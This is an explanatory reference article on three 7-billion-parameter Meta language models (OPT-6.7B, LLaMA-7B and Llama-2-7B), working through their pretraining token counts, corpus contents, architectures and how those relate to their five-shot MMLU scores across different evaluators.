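# OPT, LLaMA and Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters, and how pretraining token counts relate to benchmark scores

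## What a base model, a token count and an MMLU score are

OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B are language models that Meta released in May 2022, February 2023 and July 2023. They are almost the same size, and much academic work on language models starts from one of them because Meta let researchers download them. Each newer model processed more text in training than the one before it and scores higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam commonly used to measure what a language model knows. Checking whether the extra text produced the higher scores requires understanding what a token count and an MMLU score measure.

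### Predicting the next token

A language model computes a probability for each thing that could come next in a stretch of text. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is". A decent model gives "Berlin" a high probability here and "banana" almost none. Models acquire this ability in pretraining, the long first stage of their training. At every position in a huge collection of text, called the corpus, a training program compares the model's probabilities with what actually comes next, then adjusts the model slightly to make the true continuation more probable. The correct continuations are already in the text, so developers can use trillions of words without anyone labeling them.

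The error has an exact definition. In the notation of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), pretraining makes this average as small as it can:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})\right]$$

$x_{1:k}$ is the text so far, $x_{k+1}$ is the piece that follows it in the corpus, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current settings θ, gave to that piece. With natural logarithms, the error is measured in nats. The error at a position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the true continuation a probability of 50%, 4.6 nats if it gave 1%, and zero if it gave 100%. The training loss is the average error over the training text. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 possible continuations would have a loss of about 10.4 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the true continuation typically gets a probability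 of about 13.5%. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, or about 7.4 for a loss of 2 nats.

The settings θ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124,439,808 of them (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*). About 39 million of these are in tables that turn each piece of text, and its position, into a list of 768 numbers. Nearly all the rest are in twelve layers of identical structure that transform those lists step by step. A "7B" model such as LLaMA-7B has roughly 6.7 billion parameters, about 54 times as many. At 16 bits each, they fill a little over 13 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU).

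A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces called tokens. In the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, LLaMA's tokenizer turns "Hello this is a test" into six numbers: 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263 and 1243. The 1 marks the start of the text, and each of the other numbers is one word's entry in a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer splits rarer words into parts. *SentencePiece* (Kudo and Richardson, 2018) describes the tool that Meta used for LLaMA's tokenizer. It shows "Hello world." split into four tokens ("Hello", "wor", "ld" and the full stop) and, with a vocabulary of only 1,000 entries, into five ("He", "ll", "o", "world" and the full stop).

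A token count depends on the tokenizer as well as the text. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) split every number into single digits, so "1945" becomes four tokens. Llama 2 uses the same tokenizer, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 entries. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2's tokenizer, which has 50,257. A billion OPT tokens and a billion LLaMA tokens are therefore somewhat different amounts of text, though the difference is probably small compared with the gaps between the models' token counts. Losses are also hard to compare across tokenizers, because each is an average per token. When Zhang and colleagues compared OPT's perplexity on dialogue with that of other models, they first converted every figure to GPT-2's tokens.

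The number of tokens a model "was trained on" can also be ambiguous, because it may or may not include repeats. Suppose a developer trains a model on three passes, or epochs, through a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The corpus has 100 billion unique tokens, but the model's token budget, which counts repeats, is 300 billion. Developers can choose to repeat only the parts they value most, as Meta did with Wikipedia and books for LLaMA, so the number of epochs can differ between parts of the data.

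### Base models, fine-tuning and open weights

A base model is a model that has had no training beyond pretraining, and it only continues text. If given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, because questions often follow one another on web pages and exam sheets.

Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains that the algorithm is often the same, but it starts from the pretrained parameters and usually uses data from a narrower field. In instruction tuning, the data are instructions paired with good responses, and the resulting model tends to do what the user asks. Meta released Llama 2 both as base models, which carry the plain name, and as fine-tuned models called Llama 2-Chat. Meta made the chat models by fine-tuning on sample responses and then running rounds of reinforcement learning based on human preferences between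 responses (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). "Llama-2-7B" here always means the base model.

Fine-tuned models learn much of what they can do during pretraining. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence that the later stages mainly raise the chance of a useful answer at the first attempt. Fine-tuning can still change benchmark scores. When Touvron and colleagues briefly instruction-tuned the largest LLaMA, its MMLU score rose from 63.4% to 68.9% without further pretraining. Fine-tuning can also lower scores. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models grade-school maths problems and had them reason step by step without worked examples. Base models consistently beat their instruction-tuned versions, by as much as 32.67% for the 70-billion-parameter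 Llama 3. The tuned versions caught up only when the prompt included solved problems. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of pretraining text should therefore use only base models.

All three models are open-weight, meaning outsiders can download the trained parameters. Zhang and colleagues argued for this kind of release in 2022 because the public could use some large models through paid interfaces, but only a few rich laboratories had the models themselves, which held back research on how they work and on faults such as bias and toxic output. With the parameters on its own machines, a university group can look inside the model, fine-tune it and measure what changed. The downloaded copy also stays the same. Stoltz and colleagues point out that a company can withdraw a model it serves online, or alter it without changing the version name, whereas two groups with the same downloaded file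 can check each other's results.

Fine-tuning an existing base model also saves a lot of money. Touvron and colleagues report that pretraining Llama-2-7B took 184,320 GPU hours, which would be more than two and a half years on one machine with eight GPUs of the same type. Fine-tuning the finished model takes far less computing, and a modest academic budget can cover it.

Open weights do not include the training text, though some developers publish that too. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) released nearly all of their corpus along with the model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. Meta published descriptions of its corpora instead, so anyone who wants to know exactly what text LLaMA-7B processed, or whether it included a given exam question, has to rely on those descriptions and on indirect tests.

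### How MMLU works

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) to measure "knowledge acquired during pretraining", which is why people often connect its scores with token counts. Earlier benchmarks usually came with many training questions, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought was a poor model of learning. They noted that there are fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions, while one American legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes, and that people don't learn the law from practice tests alone. So they supplied few training questions and assumed that the model had learned what it needed from reading.

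MMLU covers 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, virology, marketing, world religions and professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Five questions in each subject serve as worked examples, 1,540 are for adjusting a model's settings, and 14,079 form the test set, with at least 100 in every subject. These add up to 15,904, but the paper states a total of 15,908 and does not explain the difference. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

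In the standard five-shot procedure, the model receives a line naming the subject, then the five worked examples with their answers, then the test question without one. The programmer who set up the test for the LLaMA paper described the layout in a discussion on Hugging Face. With an invented geography question, and only one of the five examples written out, it looks roughly like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about geography.

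Which of these rivers flows into the Black Sea?
A. Rhine
B. Danube
C. Rhône
D. Elbe
Answer: B

(four more solved questions)

Which of these cities lies south of the equator?
A. Cairo
B. Mumbai
C. Lima
D. Madrid
Answer:
```

The model then computes probabilities for the next token, as it does with any text. Suppose it gives A 11%, B 17%, C 38% and D 14%, with the remaining 20% spread over the rest of its vocabulary. In this method, called letter scoring, the scoring program compares only the four letters, takes the most likely one, C, as the model's answer, and marks it correct. The model doesn't write out an answer or an explanation. Other teams score the same questions in other ways, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* documents wide gaps between the results.

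The final score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the correct letter the highest probability. The size of that probability doesn't matter, so a correct letter that leads with 38% counts the same as one with 99%. This is one reason why the loss and the score don't always move together. Training might raise the probability of the correct answer, Lima, from 10% to 16% while Mumbai stays at 17%. The model has improved, but the question is still marked wrong. If Lima gained two more percentage points, it would be marked correct.

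Each percentage point on the test set represents about 141 questions. A program that picked answers at random would score within about 0.7 points of 25% in 95% of attempts, so an overall score of 28% is unlikely to be luck. In a subject with only 100 test questions, the same program would often score at least four points above or below 25%, so small differences within one subject mean little.

Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get 89.8%, based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses. They also tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, got 43.9% overall, with 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry. The version with 6.7 billion parameters got 24.9%, about the same as random guessing among four answers.

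MMLU is no longer hard for the best systems. GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023, and Stoltz and colleagues list MMLU among the well-known but superseded tests. It is still informative for models of about 7 billion parameters from 2022 and 2023, because their scores range upward from chance level.

### Tokens as an explanation

OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B are about the same size as the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 but do not all match its MMLU score, so size alone cannot explain the differences between them. When one 7B model was trained on more tokens than another and scores higher, how much of the gain comes from the tokens? This reference is about that question.

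The clean way to measure how token count affects benchmark scores would be to train one design twice on the same mixture of text, with the same tokenizer, and change only the number of tokens. But each new model Meta released also had a different corpus and changes to the design or the training recipe, any of which could affect its score.

People have linked MMLU scores to the amount of pretraining data since the benchmark was introduced. Hendrycks and colleagues compared UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 3 billion parameters, with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. UnifiedQA scored 43.7% and GPT-2 scored 32.4%, which they took as a sign that a larger pretraining corpus can raise accuracy. That may be true, but UnifiedQA also had twice the parameters and a different architecture, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the corpus.

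*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* also reports a small test of extra pretraining. RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model, scored 32.8% on MMLU's professional law section after fine-tuning on about 2,000 extra law questions. When it was first given more pretraining, on roughly 1.6 million summaries of court cases, and then fine-tuned the same way, it scored 36.1%. The score was about three points higher, but the extra pretraining text was all legal. Without a matching run on the same quantity of ordinary text, we can't tell whether the amount or the subject made the difference.

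## What OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B were trained on

LLaMA-7B processed more than three times as many tokens as OPT-6.7B, and Llama-2-7B processed twice as many as LLaMA-7B. Five-shot MMLU scores also rose, from 24.6% for OPT-6.7B (reported in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*) to 45.3% for Llama-2-7B. To explain the rise, we first need to work out what each model processed, which takes some arithmetic because several of the totals in Meta's papers are easy to misread.

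### Design and training recipe

All three models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention step, in which each position in the text gathers information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the list of numbers at each position separately. OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-7B both have 32 layers, 32 parallel attention heads per layer, and lists of 4,096 numbers. These dimensions determine nearly all of the parameter count. For lists of length d, the attention step has about 4d² parameters and the feed-forward step about 8d². With d = 4,096, each layer has about 201 million parameters, and 32 layers have 6.44 billion. The vocabulary tables account for most of the rest.

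The differences are inside the layers. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's design for OPT. Its feed-forward step stretches the list to 4d numbers, replaces every negative number with zero (an operation called ReLU) and shrinks the list again:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2$$

LLaMA uses a variant called SwiGLU:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \left(\text{Swish}(xW_1) \odot xW_3\right)W_2$$

Swish is a smoother version of ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so one stretched copy of the list scales each entry of the other. This needs three matrices instead of two, so Touvron and colleagues stretched the list to only two-thirds of 4d in LLaMA. The three matrices then have 8d² parameters in total, the same as OPT's two.

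The models also encode word order differently. OPT has a learned table with an entry for each position in the text, and it adds the entry for a token's position to that token's list of numbers at the start. LLaMA uses rotary embeddings (RoPE). In every layer, it rotates the numbers that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position, so the result of comparing two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Both models rescale the numbers before each step to keep training stable. OPT uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. LLaMA uses RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the average.

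OPT was also trained with dropout, which sets a random 10% of the values inside the network to zero at each step to keep the model from relying too heavily on any of them. Touvron and colleagues list no dropout among the training settings for LLaMA or Llama 2.

All three runs used the AdamW optimizer with the same weight decay and ended with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) at 10% of its peak. OPT-6.7B processed 2 million tokens per step, and its learning rate peaked at 0.00012 and then fell linearly. LLaMA-7B processed 4 million tokens per step, and its learning rate peaked at 0.0003 and then fell along a cosine curve. The learning rate warmed up from near zero to its peak over 375 million tokens for OPT-6.7B and about 8 billion for LLaMA-7B.

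Llama-2-7B keeps LLaMA's design and training program almost unchanged. The main differences from LLaMA-7B are the training text, the number of training tokens and the context length, the amount of text the model can take in at once, which doubled from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,000. The 34-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 also use grouped-query attention, which saves memory by letting attention heads share some of their work, but the 7B model does not.

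Meta published the computing time for LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B, which used the same type of GPU, but not for OPT-6.7B. LLaMA-7B took 82,432 GPU-hours for 1 trillion tokens, or about 12.1 million tokens per GPU-hour. Llama-2-7B took 184,320 GPU-hours for 2 trillion tokens, or about 10.9 million per GPU-hour. Llama-2-7B's longer context may explain part of the slowdown, since attention has more pairs of tokens to compare.

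Zhang and colleagues describe the training hardware only for OPT-175B, the largest OPT model. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues estimated that OPT-175B took 809,472 GPU-hours, assuming 34 days on 992 GPUs. Scaling that down in proportion to model size gives about 31,000 GPU-hours for OPT-6.7B. At LLaMA-7B's training speed, the same run would have taken about 25,000 GPU-hours. By either estimate, OPT-6.7B probably used less than half as much compute as LLaMA-7B.

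The release terms became looser over time. Zhang and colleagues released every OPT model up to 66 billion parameters under a license that forbids commercial use, and offered the 175-billion-parameter model to researchers on request. Meta released LLaMA "to the research community". It released Llama 2 under its own license for both research and commercial use.

| | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B |
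|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2022, non-commercial license | February 2023, for research | July 2023, research and commercial use |
| Unique tokens in the corpus | About 180 billion | About 1.26 trillion (calculated); the model read about 0.96 trillion of them | Not published |
| Token budget | 300 billion | 1.0 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 45 | About 150 | About 300 |
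| Sources | Reddit, web pages, news, books, patents, Wikipedia, subtitles, maths problems | Web pages, code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange | "Publicly available" sources, not named |
| Tokenizer | GPT-2's, about 50,000 entries | SentencePiece, about 32,000 entries | Same as LLaMA-7B |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens | About 2,000 tokens | About 4,000 tokens |
| Activation | ReLU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU |
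| Position encoding | Learned table | Rotary | Rotary |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm |
| Dropout | 10% | None listed | None listed |
| GPU-hours | Not published | 82,432 | 184,320 |

### OPT: 180 billion tokens or 300 billion

Some papers give OPT's token count as 180 billion and others as 300 billion. Both numbers come from Zhang and colleagues, who describe a corpus of "roughly 180B tokens" (800 GB) and a learning rate that falls over 300 billion tokens. Hugging Face staff gave the smaller number in the model card they wrote for OPT. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open training corpus, also states that OPT "was trained on 180B tokens".

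Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) report in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* that every OPT model processed 300 billion tokens, 180 billion of them unique. This is better evidence than the learning-rate schedule, because a developer can stop a run before the schedule ends. Three of them had worked on OPT, and the group got the intermediate checkpoints from OPT's developers. Their step counts agree with the total. The 6.7B model took 150,000 steps of 2 million tokens, the 1.3B model took 300,000 steps of 1 million, and the 13B model took 75,000 steps of 4 million, which is 300 billion tokens in each case.

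Training OPT-6.7B therefore took about 1.7 passes through its corpus on average. Xia and colleagues point out that earlier studies found better results from training on text without repeats, so OPT's 300 billion tokens probably improved the model less than 300 billion tokens of fresh text would have.

LLaMA-7B processed 3.3 times as many tokens as OPT-6.7B, counting repeats. Using OPT's corpus size instead of the number of tokens it processed would wrongly give a ratio of 5.6. LLaMA-7B did read roughly 5 times as much distinct text as OPT-6.7B, but that ratio compares the unique token counts of both models.

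### What was in OPT's corpus

Zhang and colleagues combined text from three existing collections:

- From the data used to train RoBERTa, they took BookCorpus (more than 10,000 unpublished books), CC-Stories (web pages that read like stories) and an updated set of news articles, crawled between September 2016 and September 2021.
- From the Pile, a public collection with 22 parts, they took eight: general web pages, OpenWebText2 (pages that Reddit users linked to), Wikipedia, US patents, Project Gutenberg books, film and television subtitles, Hacker News discussions and DM Mathematics, a set of computer-generated maths problems.
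- From Pushshift, an archive of Reddit, they took comment threads. A thread branches whenever two people reply to the same comment, so they kept only the longest chain in each thread and discarded the other branches. This cut the Reddit text by about 66%.

Zhang and colleagues left out the other 14 parts of the Pile: arXiv papers, PubMed Central articles, PubMed abstracts, Stack Exchange, GitHub code, FreeLaw (US court opinions), Books3, BookCorpus2, PhilPapers (philosophy papers), NIH ExPorter (summaries of medical research grants), European Parliament proceedings, YouTube subtitles, Ubuntu chat logs and the Enron emails. They found that some parts made training less stable, because the size of the adjustments at each step would spike when they trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Other parts were "otherwise deemed unsuitable". They did not say which parts they left out for which reason.

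The omitted parts of the Pile contain much of its specialist text on medicine, law, philosophy, physics and computer science, all of which MMLU tests. OPT still had Wikipedia, patents and whatever its web pages and books covered, but its corpus had much less academic and professional writing than the full Pile. This could have limited its MMLU score regardless of how many tokens it was trained on.

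Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of each source. *Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (2024) reports token counts for 10 of OPT's 12 datasets, rebuilt from public copies and counted with OPT's tokenizer. The eight Pile parts came to about 110 billion tokens, including 53 billion of general web pages, 16 billion from OpenWebText2, 12 billion from Wikipedia and 10 billion of patents. BookCorpus added 1 billion.

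Their count for Reddit was 264 billion tokens, more than the 180 billion in OPT's corpus. The rebuilt dataset had about 6 billion entries, which suggests that they counted individual comments before branches were cut. Removing 66% of the tokens would leave about 90 billion. Adding the Pile parts and BookCorpus brings the total to about 200 billion, which is above 180 billion even without the news articles and CC-Stories.

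Duplicate removal probably accounts for the excess. Zhang and colleagues deleted documents that were at least 95% similar to another, dividing the number of pieces two documents share by the number of distinct pieces across the two. They reported that the Pile was "particularly full of duplicate documents". Reddit may therefore have supplied between a third and a half of OPT's corpus. This estimate is rough, but Zhang and colleagues also mention a "significant presence of unmoderated social media discussions" when explaining why OPT-175B was good at detecting hate speech.

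*Dolma* also notes that Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they filtered their text for quality, removed toxic or personal material, or took out test questions. They did delete repetitive phrases, such as "Chapter One" and the notice that opens Project Gutenberg books.

### LLaMA-7B's published mixture

Touvron and colleagues described LLaMA's corpus in much more detail. About 82% of its training tokens came from English web pages, mostly from CommonCrawl, a public archive of the web. The researchers used five CommonCrawl snapshots from 2017 to 2020, deleted duplicate lines, dropped pages in other languages and removed low-quality text with a simple statistical language model. They then trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited as references on Wikipedia from random pages, and kept only those that resembled the references. The rest of the web text came from C4, an existing dataset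 with its own filters, such as a check for punctuation.

Among the smaller sources, the code came from GitHub projects with permissive licenses, and the Wikipedia text was from mid-2022 and covered 20 languages. The books came from Project Gutenberg and Books3, and Touvron and colleagues removed any book that overlapped another by more than 90%. They used the LaTeX source files of arXiv papers and cut the bibliography and everything before the first section. They took questions and answers from the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites and sorted the answers by score.

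LLaMA's corpus therefore included arXiv papers, Stack Exchange, GitHub code and Books3, all of which Zhang and colleagues had left out when they selected from the Pile. It had no separate collections of Reddit threads, patents, subtitles or news, although its web pages surely included some text of those kinds.

Touvron and colleagues published the number of passes through each source for a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the 33B and 65B models. LLaMA-7B was trained on 1.0 trillion tokens of the same mixture, so its passes are the published numbers divided by 1.4. For Wikipedia, that gives 1.75 passes instead of 2.45.

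The same numbers give the size of each source in tokens. Wikipedia made up 4.5% of the larger models' 1.4 trillion training tokens, or 63 billion. Training passed over it 2.45 times, so Wikipedia itself had about 25.7 billion tokens. In the table below, the shares, the passes at 1.4 trillion tokens and the disk sizes are from Touvron and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from them.

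| Source | Share of tokens read | Passes at 1.4 trillion tokens | Passes by LLaMA-7B | Size of source (billion tokens) | Disk size (GB) | Bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl web pages | 67% | 1.10 | 0.79 | 853 | 3,300 | 3.9 |
| C4 web pages | 15% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 198 | 783 | 4.0 |
| GitHub code | 4.5% | 0.64 | 0.46 | 98 | 328 | 3.3 |
| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 2.45 | 1.75 | 26 | 83 | 3.2 |
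| Books | 4.5% | 2.23 | 1.59 | 28 | 85 | 3.0 |
| arXiv papers | 2.5% | 1.06 | 0.76 | 33 | 92 | 2.8 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.0% | 1.03 | 0.74 | 27 | 78 | 2.9 |
| Total | 100% | | | 1,263 | 4,749 | 3.8 |

LLaMA-7B was trained on 1 trillion tokens, of which about 964 billion were unique, assuming the training program finished each source before starting it again. Only Wikipedia and the books were repeated. Together they contain about 54 billion unique tokens and supplied 90 billion training tokens. The other sources supplied the remaining 910 billion without repeats, and training left unused about a fifth of the web pages and more than half of the code that Meta had prepared. About 4% of LLaMA-7B's tokens were therefore repeats, compared with about 40% of OPT-6.7B's.

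Touvron and colleagues write that the whole training dataset contains "roughly 1.4T tokens", but their table implies about 1.26 trillion. The larger figure is most likely the number of tokens the two largest models processed, including the repeated Wikipedia and book text.

### Llama-2-7B and the "40% more" tokens

Meta published the data mixture for LLaMA but not for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues describe the Llama 2 data as a new mix from publicly available sources, excluding data from Meta's products and services. The data ends in September 2022. They cleaned it more thoroughly than before and tried to leave out sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals.

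They also report "up-sampling the most factual sources" to increase the model's knowledge and reduce false statements. Up-sampling a source means giving it a larger share of training than its share of the corpus, usually by repeating it. LLaMA's training already did this with Wikipedia, which made up about 2% of the corpus but 4.5% of what the models were trained on. Touvron and colleagues don't say which sources they counted as factual for Llama 2 or how far they raised their share. MMLU tests factual knowledge, so this change could have raised Llama 2's score even if the token budget had stayed the same.

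Llama-2-7B processed 2.0 trillion tokens in pretraining, twice as many as LLaMA-7B. The Llama 2 paper reports training on "40% more total tokens" than LLaMA, but that figure compares Llama 2 with the 33B and 65B LLaMA models, which processed 1.4 trillion tokens (the exact increase is 43%). LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B processed only 1.0 trillion, while every size of Llama 2 processed 2.0 trillion.

### How much text is in a token

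Dividing each corpus's size in bytes by its token count gives its average bytes per token, and the ratio of the two averages gives a rough conversion between OPT's tokens and LLaMA's. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character.

OPT's training data averages about 4.4 bytes per token (800 GB over 180 billion tokens) and LLaMA's about 3.8 (4,749 GB over 1,263 billion tokens), so an average OPT token covers about 18% more text. At these ratios, OPT-6.7B processed about 1.3 TB of text in training and LLaMA-7B about 3.7 TB. LLaMA-7B processed 3.3 times as many tokens as OPT-6.7B but only about 2.8 times as much text.

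Part of the difference comes from the tokenizers. Both build their vocabularies by repeatedly merging pairs of characters or pieces that often occur together, and OPT's larger vocabulary has room for longer pieces. LLaMA also splits numbers into single digits, which widens the gap. The rest comes from the text. Code, LaTeX and languages other than English tend to break into shorter pieces, and LLaMA's corpus has more of all three. But even LLaMA's English web pages average only about 3.9 bytes per token, so the mixture probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

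The estimates have some error. The disk sizes may include formatting or other data that never reached the tokenizer, and Touvron and colleagues rounded the shares. LLaMA's books average 3.0 bytes per token, well below its web pages, although both are mostly ordinary prose. If LLaMA's corpus had 1.4 trillion unique tokens, the overall average would be 3.4 bytes per token instead of 3.8, and the gap with OPT would be wider.

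The difference in tokenizers also affects how much text fits in a model's context. If the text is typical of each model's corpus, 2,048 tokens hold about 9,100 characters for OPT and about 7,700 for LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B share a tokenizer, so if their training mixtures were broadly similar, Llama-2-7B's 2 trillion tokens amounted to about 7.5 TB of text.

### What Meta has not disclosed

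The missing information about training data differs by model. OPT's sources are public datasets, so outsiders could rebuild most of them. But Zhang and colleagues did not publish how much each source contributed after duplicate removal, or whether the 120 billion repeated tokens came evenly from the whole corpus or mostly from certain sources.

Touvron and colleagues listed LLaMA-7B's data sources, each source's share and the cleaning steps, so outsiders can assemble a similar corpus. It would not contain exactly the same pages, because the selection depends on details such as which pages the reference classifier accepted.

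Meta has not disclosed Llama-2-7B's data sources, their shares of the training data, or the number of unique tokens. People outside Meta therefore can't calculate how many times the model was trained on Wikipedia, as they can for LLaMA-7B. They also can't tell how much of the second trillion tokens was new text and how much was repeated "factual" text.

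## Published scores compared across models

The MMLU scores that people usually quote for these models come from two sources. OPT-6.7B scored 24.57% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran. "Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" reports 35.1% for LLaMA-7B and 45.3% for Llama-2-7B. All three scores are five-shot.

### Points per doubling

One way to relate scores to tokens is to work out how many points each doubling of the token budget seems to add. If two models score s₁ and s₂ after T₁ and T₂ tokens, the gain per doubling is

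$$g = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\log_2(T_2/T_1)}$$

Llama-2-7B processed twice as many tokens as LLaMA-7B and scored 10.2 points higher, so it gained 10.2 points per doubling. LLaMA-7B scored 10.5 points higher than OPT-6.7B, but the gain per doubling depends on how we count OPT's tokens. It is 6.1 points over 1.74 doublings if we count the 300 billion tokens OPT processed, and 4.3 points over 2.47 doublings if we count the 180 billion in its corpus.

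The apparent acceleration from 6 points to 10 is partly a result of combining scores from different evaluators. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected results for 77 base models, mostly from Hugging Face's leaderboard, and ran the leaderboard's procedure themselves where a score was missing. They list 35.7% for LLaMA-7B and 43.8% for Llama-2-7B. With those scores, and OPT at 300 billion tokens, the gain per doubling of tokens is 6.4 points from OPT to LLaMA and 8.1 points from LLaMA to Llama 2.

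A bigger problem is that OPT-6.7B scored at chance level, and a model can't do much worse than chance however little text it has processed. If Meta had stopped training OPT-6.7B at 30 billion tokens, it would probably still have scored about 25%, and the same formula would give about 2 points per doubling instead of 6.1.

### How much of a gap is chance

A model that guesses on n questions with probability p of being right has a standard error of

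$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{14{,}079}} \approx 0.0036$$

The standard error for a model that guesses and scores around 25% is about 0.36 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of about 0.7 points. If two models both guess independently, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.52 points, so chance could explain a gap of less than one point. At a score of 45%, the standard error is about 0.42 points, far smaller than the 10-point gap between LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B.

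These figures assume that every question counts equally. Some evaluators instead average the 57 subject scores, which gives more weight to questions in small subjects. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed 56 of the subjects and found a median of 173 questions per subject. If every subject had 173 questions, the 95% range around 25% would be about 0.85 points either way instead of 0.7.

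OPT-6.7B's score is well within the range expected from guessing. Hugging Face lists a higher score, 25.43%, for OPT-2.7B, which is less than half the size, and Ruan and colleagues list 26.0% for the smallest OPT, with 125 million parameters. OPT-66B got only 26.99% on the leaderboard. That is too far above 25% to be luck from independent guesses, but it is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that always favoured the same letter would score that letter's share of the answer key, which need not be exactly a quarter.

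Sampling error also leaves out differences between evaluators. Meta reports 26.8% for MPT-7B, a model from MosaicML, while the leaderboard procedure gives 28.1%. The questions and the model are the same, so the 1.3-point difference must come from how the evaluators ran the test. The gap is 8.6 points for a larger model, GPT-NeoX-20B: Touvron and colleagues list 33.6% in the LLaMA paper, and Ruan and colleagues list 25.0%. Comparisons between papers are therefore much less precise than the sampling error suggests.

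### Equal token budgets, unequal scores

The table below lists scores from three evaluators in order of token budget. The Meta column comes from the LLaMA and Llama 2 papers, and the leaderboard column from Ruan and colleagues. The Cerebras column comes from *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023) by Dey, Soboleva and colleagues, most of whom work at the chip company Cerebras. They ran many small models through one test program. The table uses 300 billion tokens for OPT, whereas Ruan and colleagues count 180 billion. A dash means none of these papers gives the figure.

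| Model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU, Meta | MMLU, leaderboard | MMLU, Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 0.15 | – | 43.9 | – |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.3 | – | 24.6 | – |
| OPT-66B | 0.3 | – | 27.0 | – |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.3 | – | 26.5 | – |
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.35 | – | – | 26.0 |
| BTLM-3B | 0.63 | – | – | 28.1 |
| MPT-7B | 1.0 | 26.8 | 28.1 | 28.6 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 1.0 | – | – | 27.7 |
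| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1.0 | – | – | 30.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1.0 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 35.3 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B v2 | 1.0 | – | – | 40.7 |
| StableLM-Alpha-7B-v2 | 1.1 | – | – | 44.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| XGen-7B | 1.5 | – | – | 36.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.0 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.4 | – | 59.8 | – |
| CodeLlama-7B | 2.5 | – | 31.1 | – |
| Yi-6B | 3.0 | – | 64.1 | – |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.0 | – | 62.0 | – |
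| Gemma-7B | 6.0 | – | 66.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0 | – | 66.5 | – |
| PaLM-8B | – | 25.4 | – | – |

Six of these models have about 7 billion parameters and processed 1.0 or 1.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, and their scores range from about 28% to 45%. Falcon-7B processed 50% more tokens than LLaMA-7B but scored close to chance. Microsoft trained phi-1.5 largely on synthetic text. Compared with OPT-6.7B, it has a fifth of the parameters and processed half as many tokens, yet it scored 43.9%, about the same as Llama-2-7B.

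Dey and colleagues report an MMLU score of 26.6% for StableLM-Alpha-7B-v2 in their summary table but 44.9% in their detailed table. The lower figure is most likely a copying error, because the summary row also repeats the reading comprehension score of the 3-billion-parameter StableLM.

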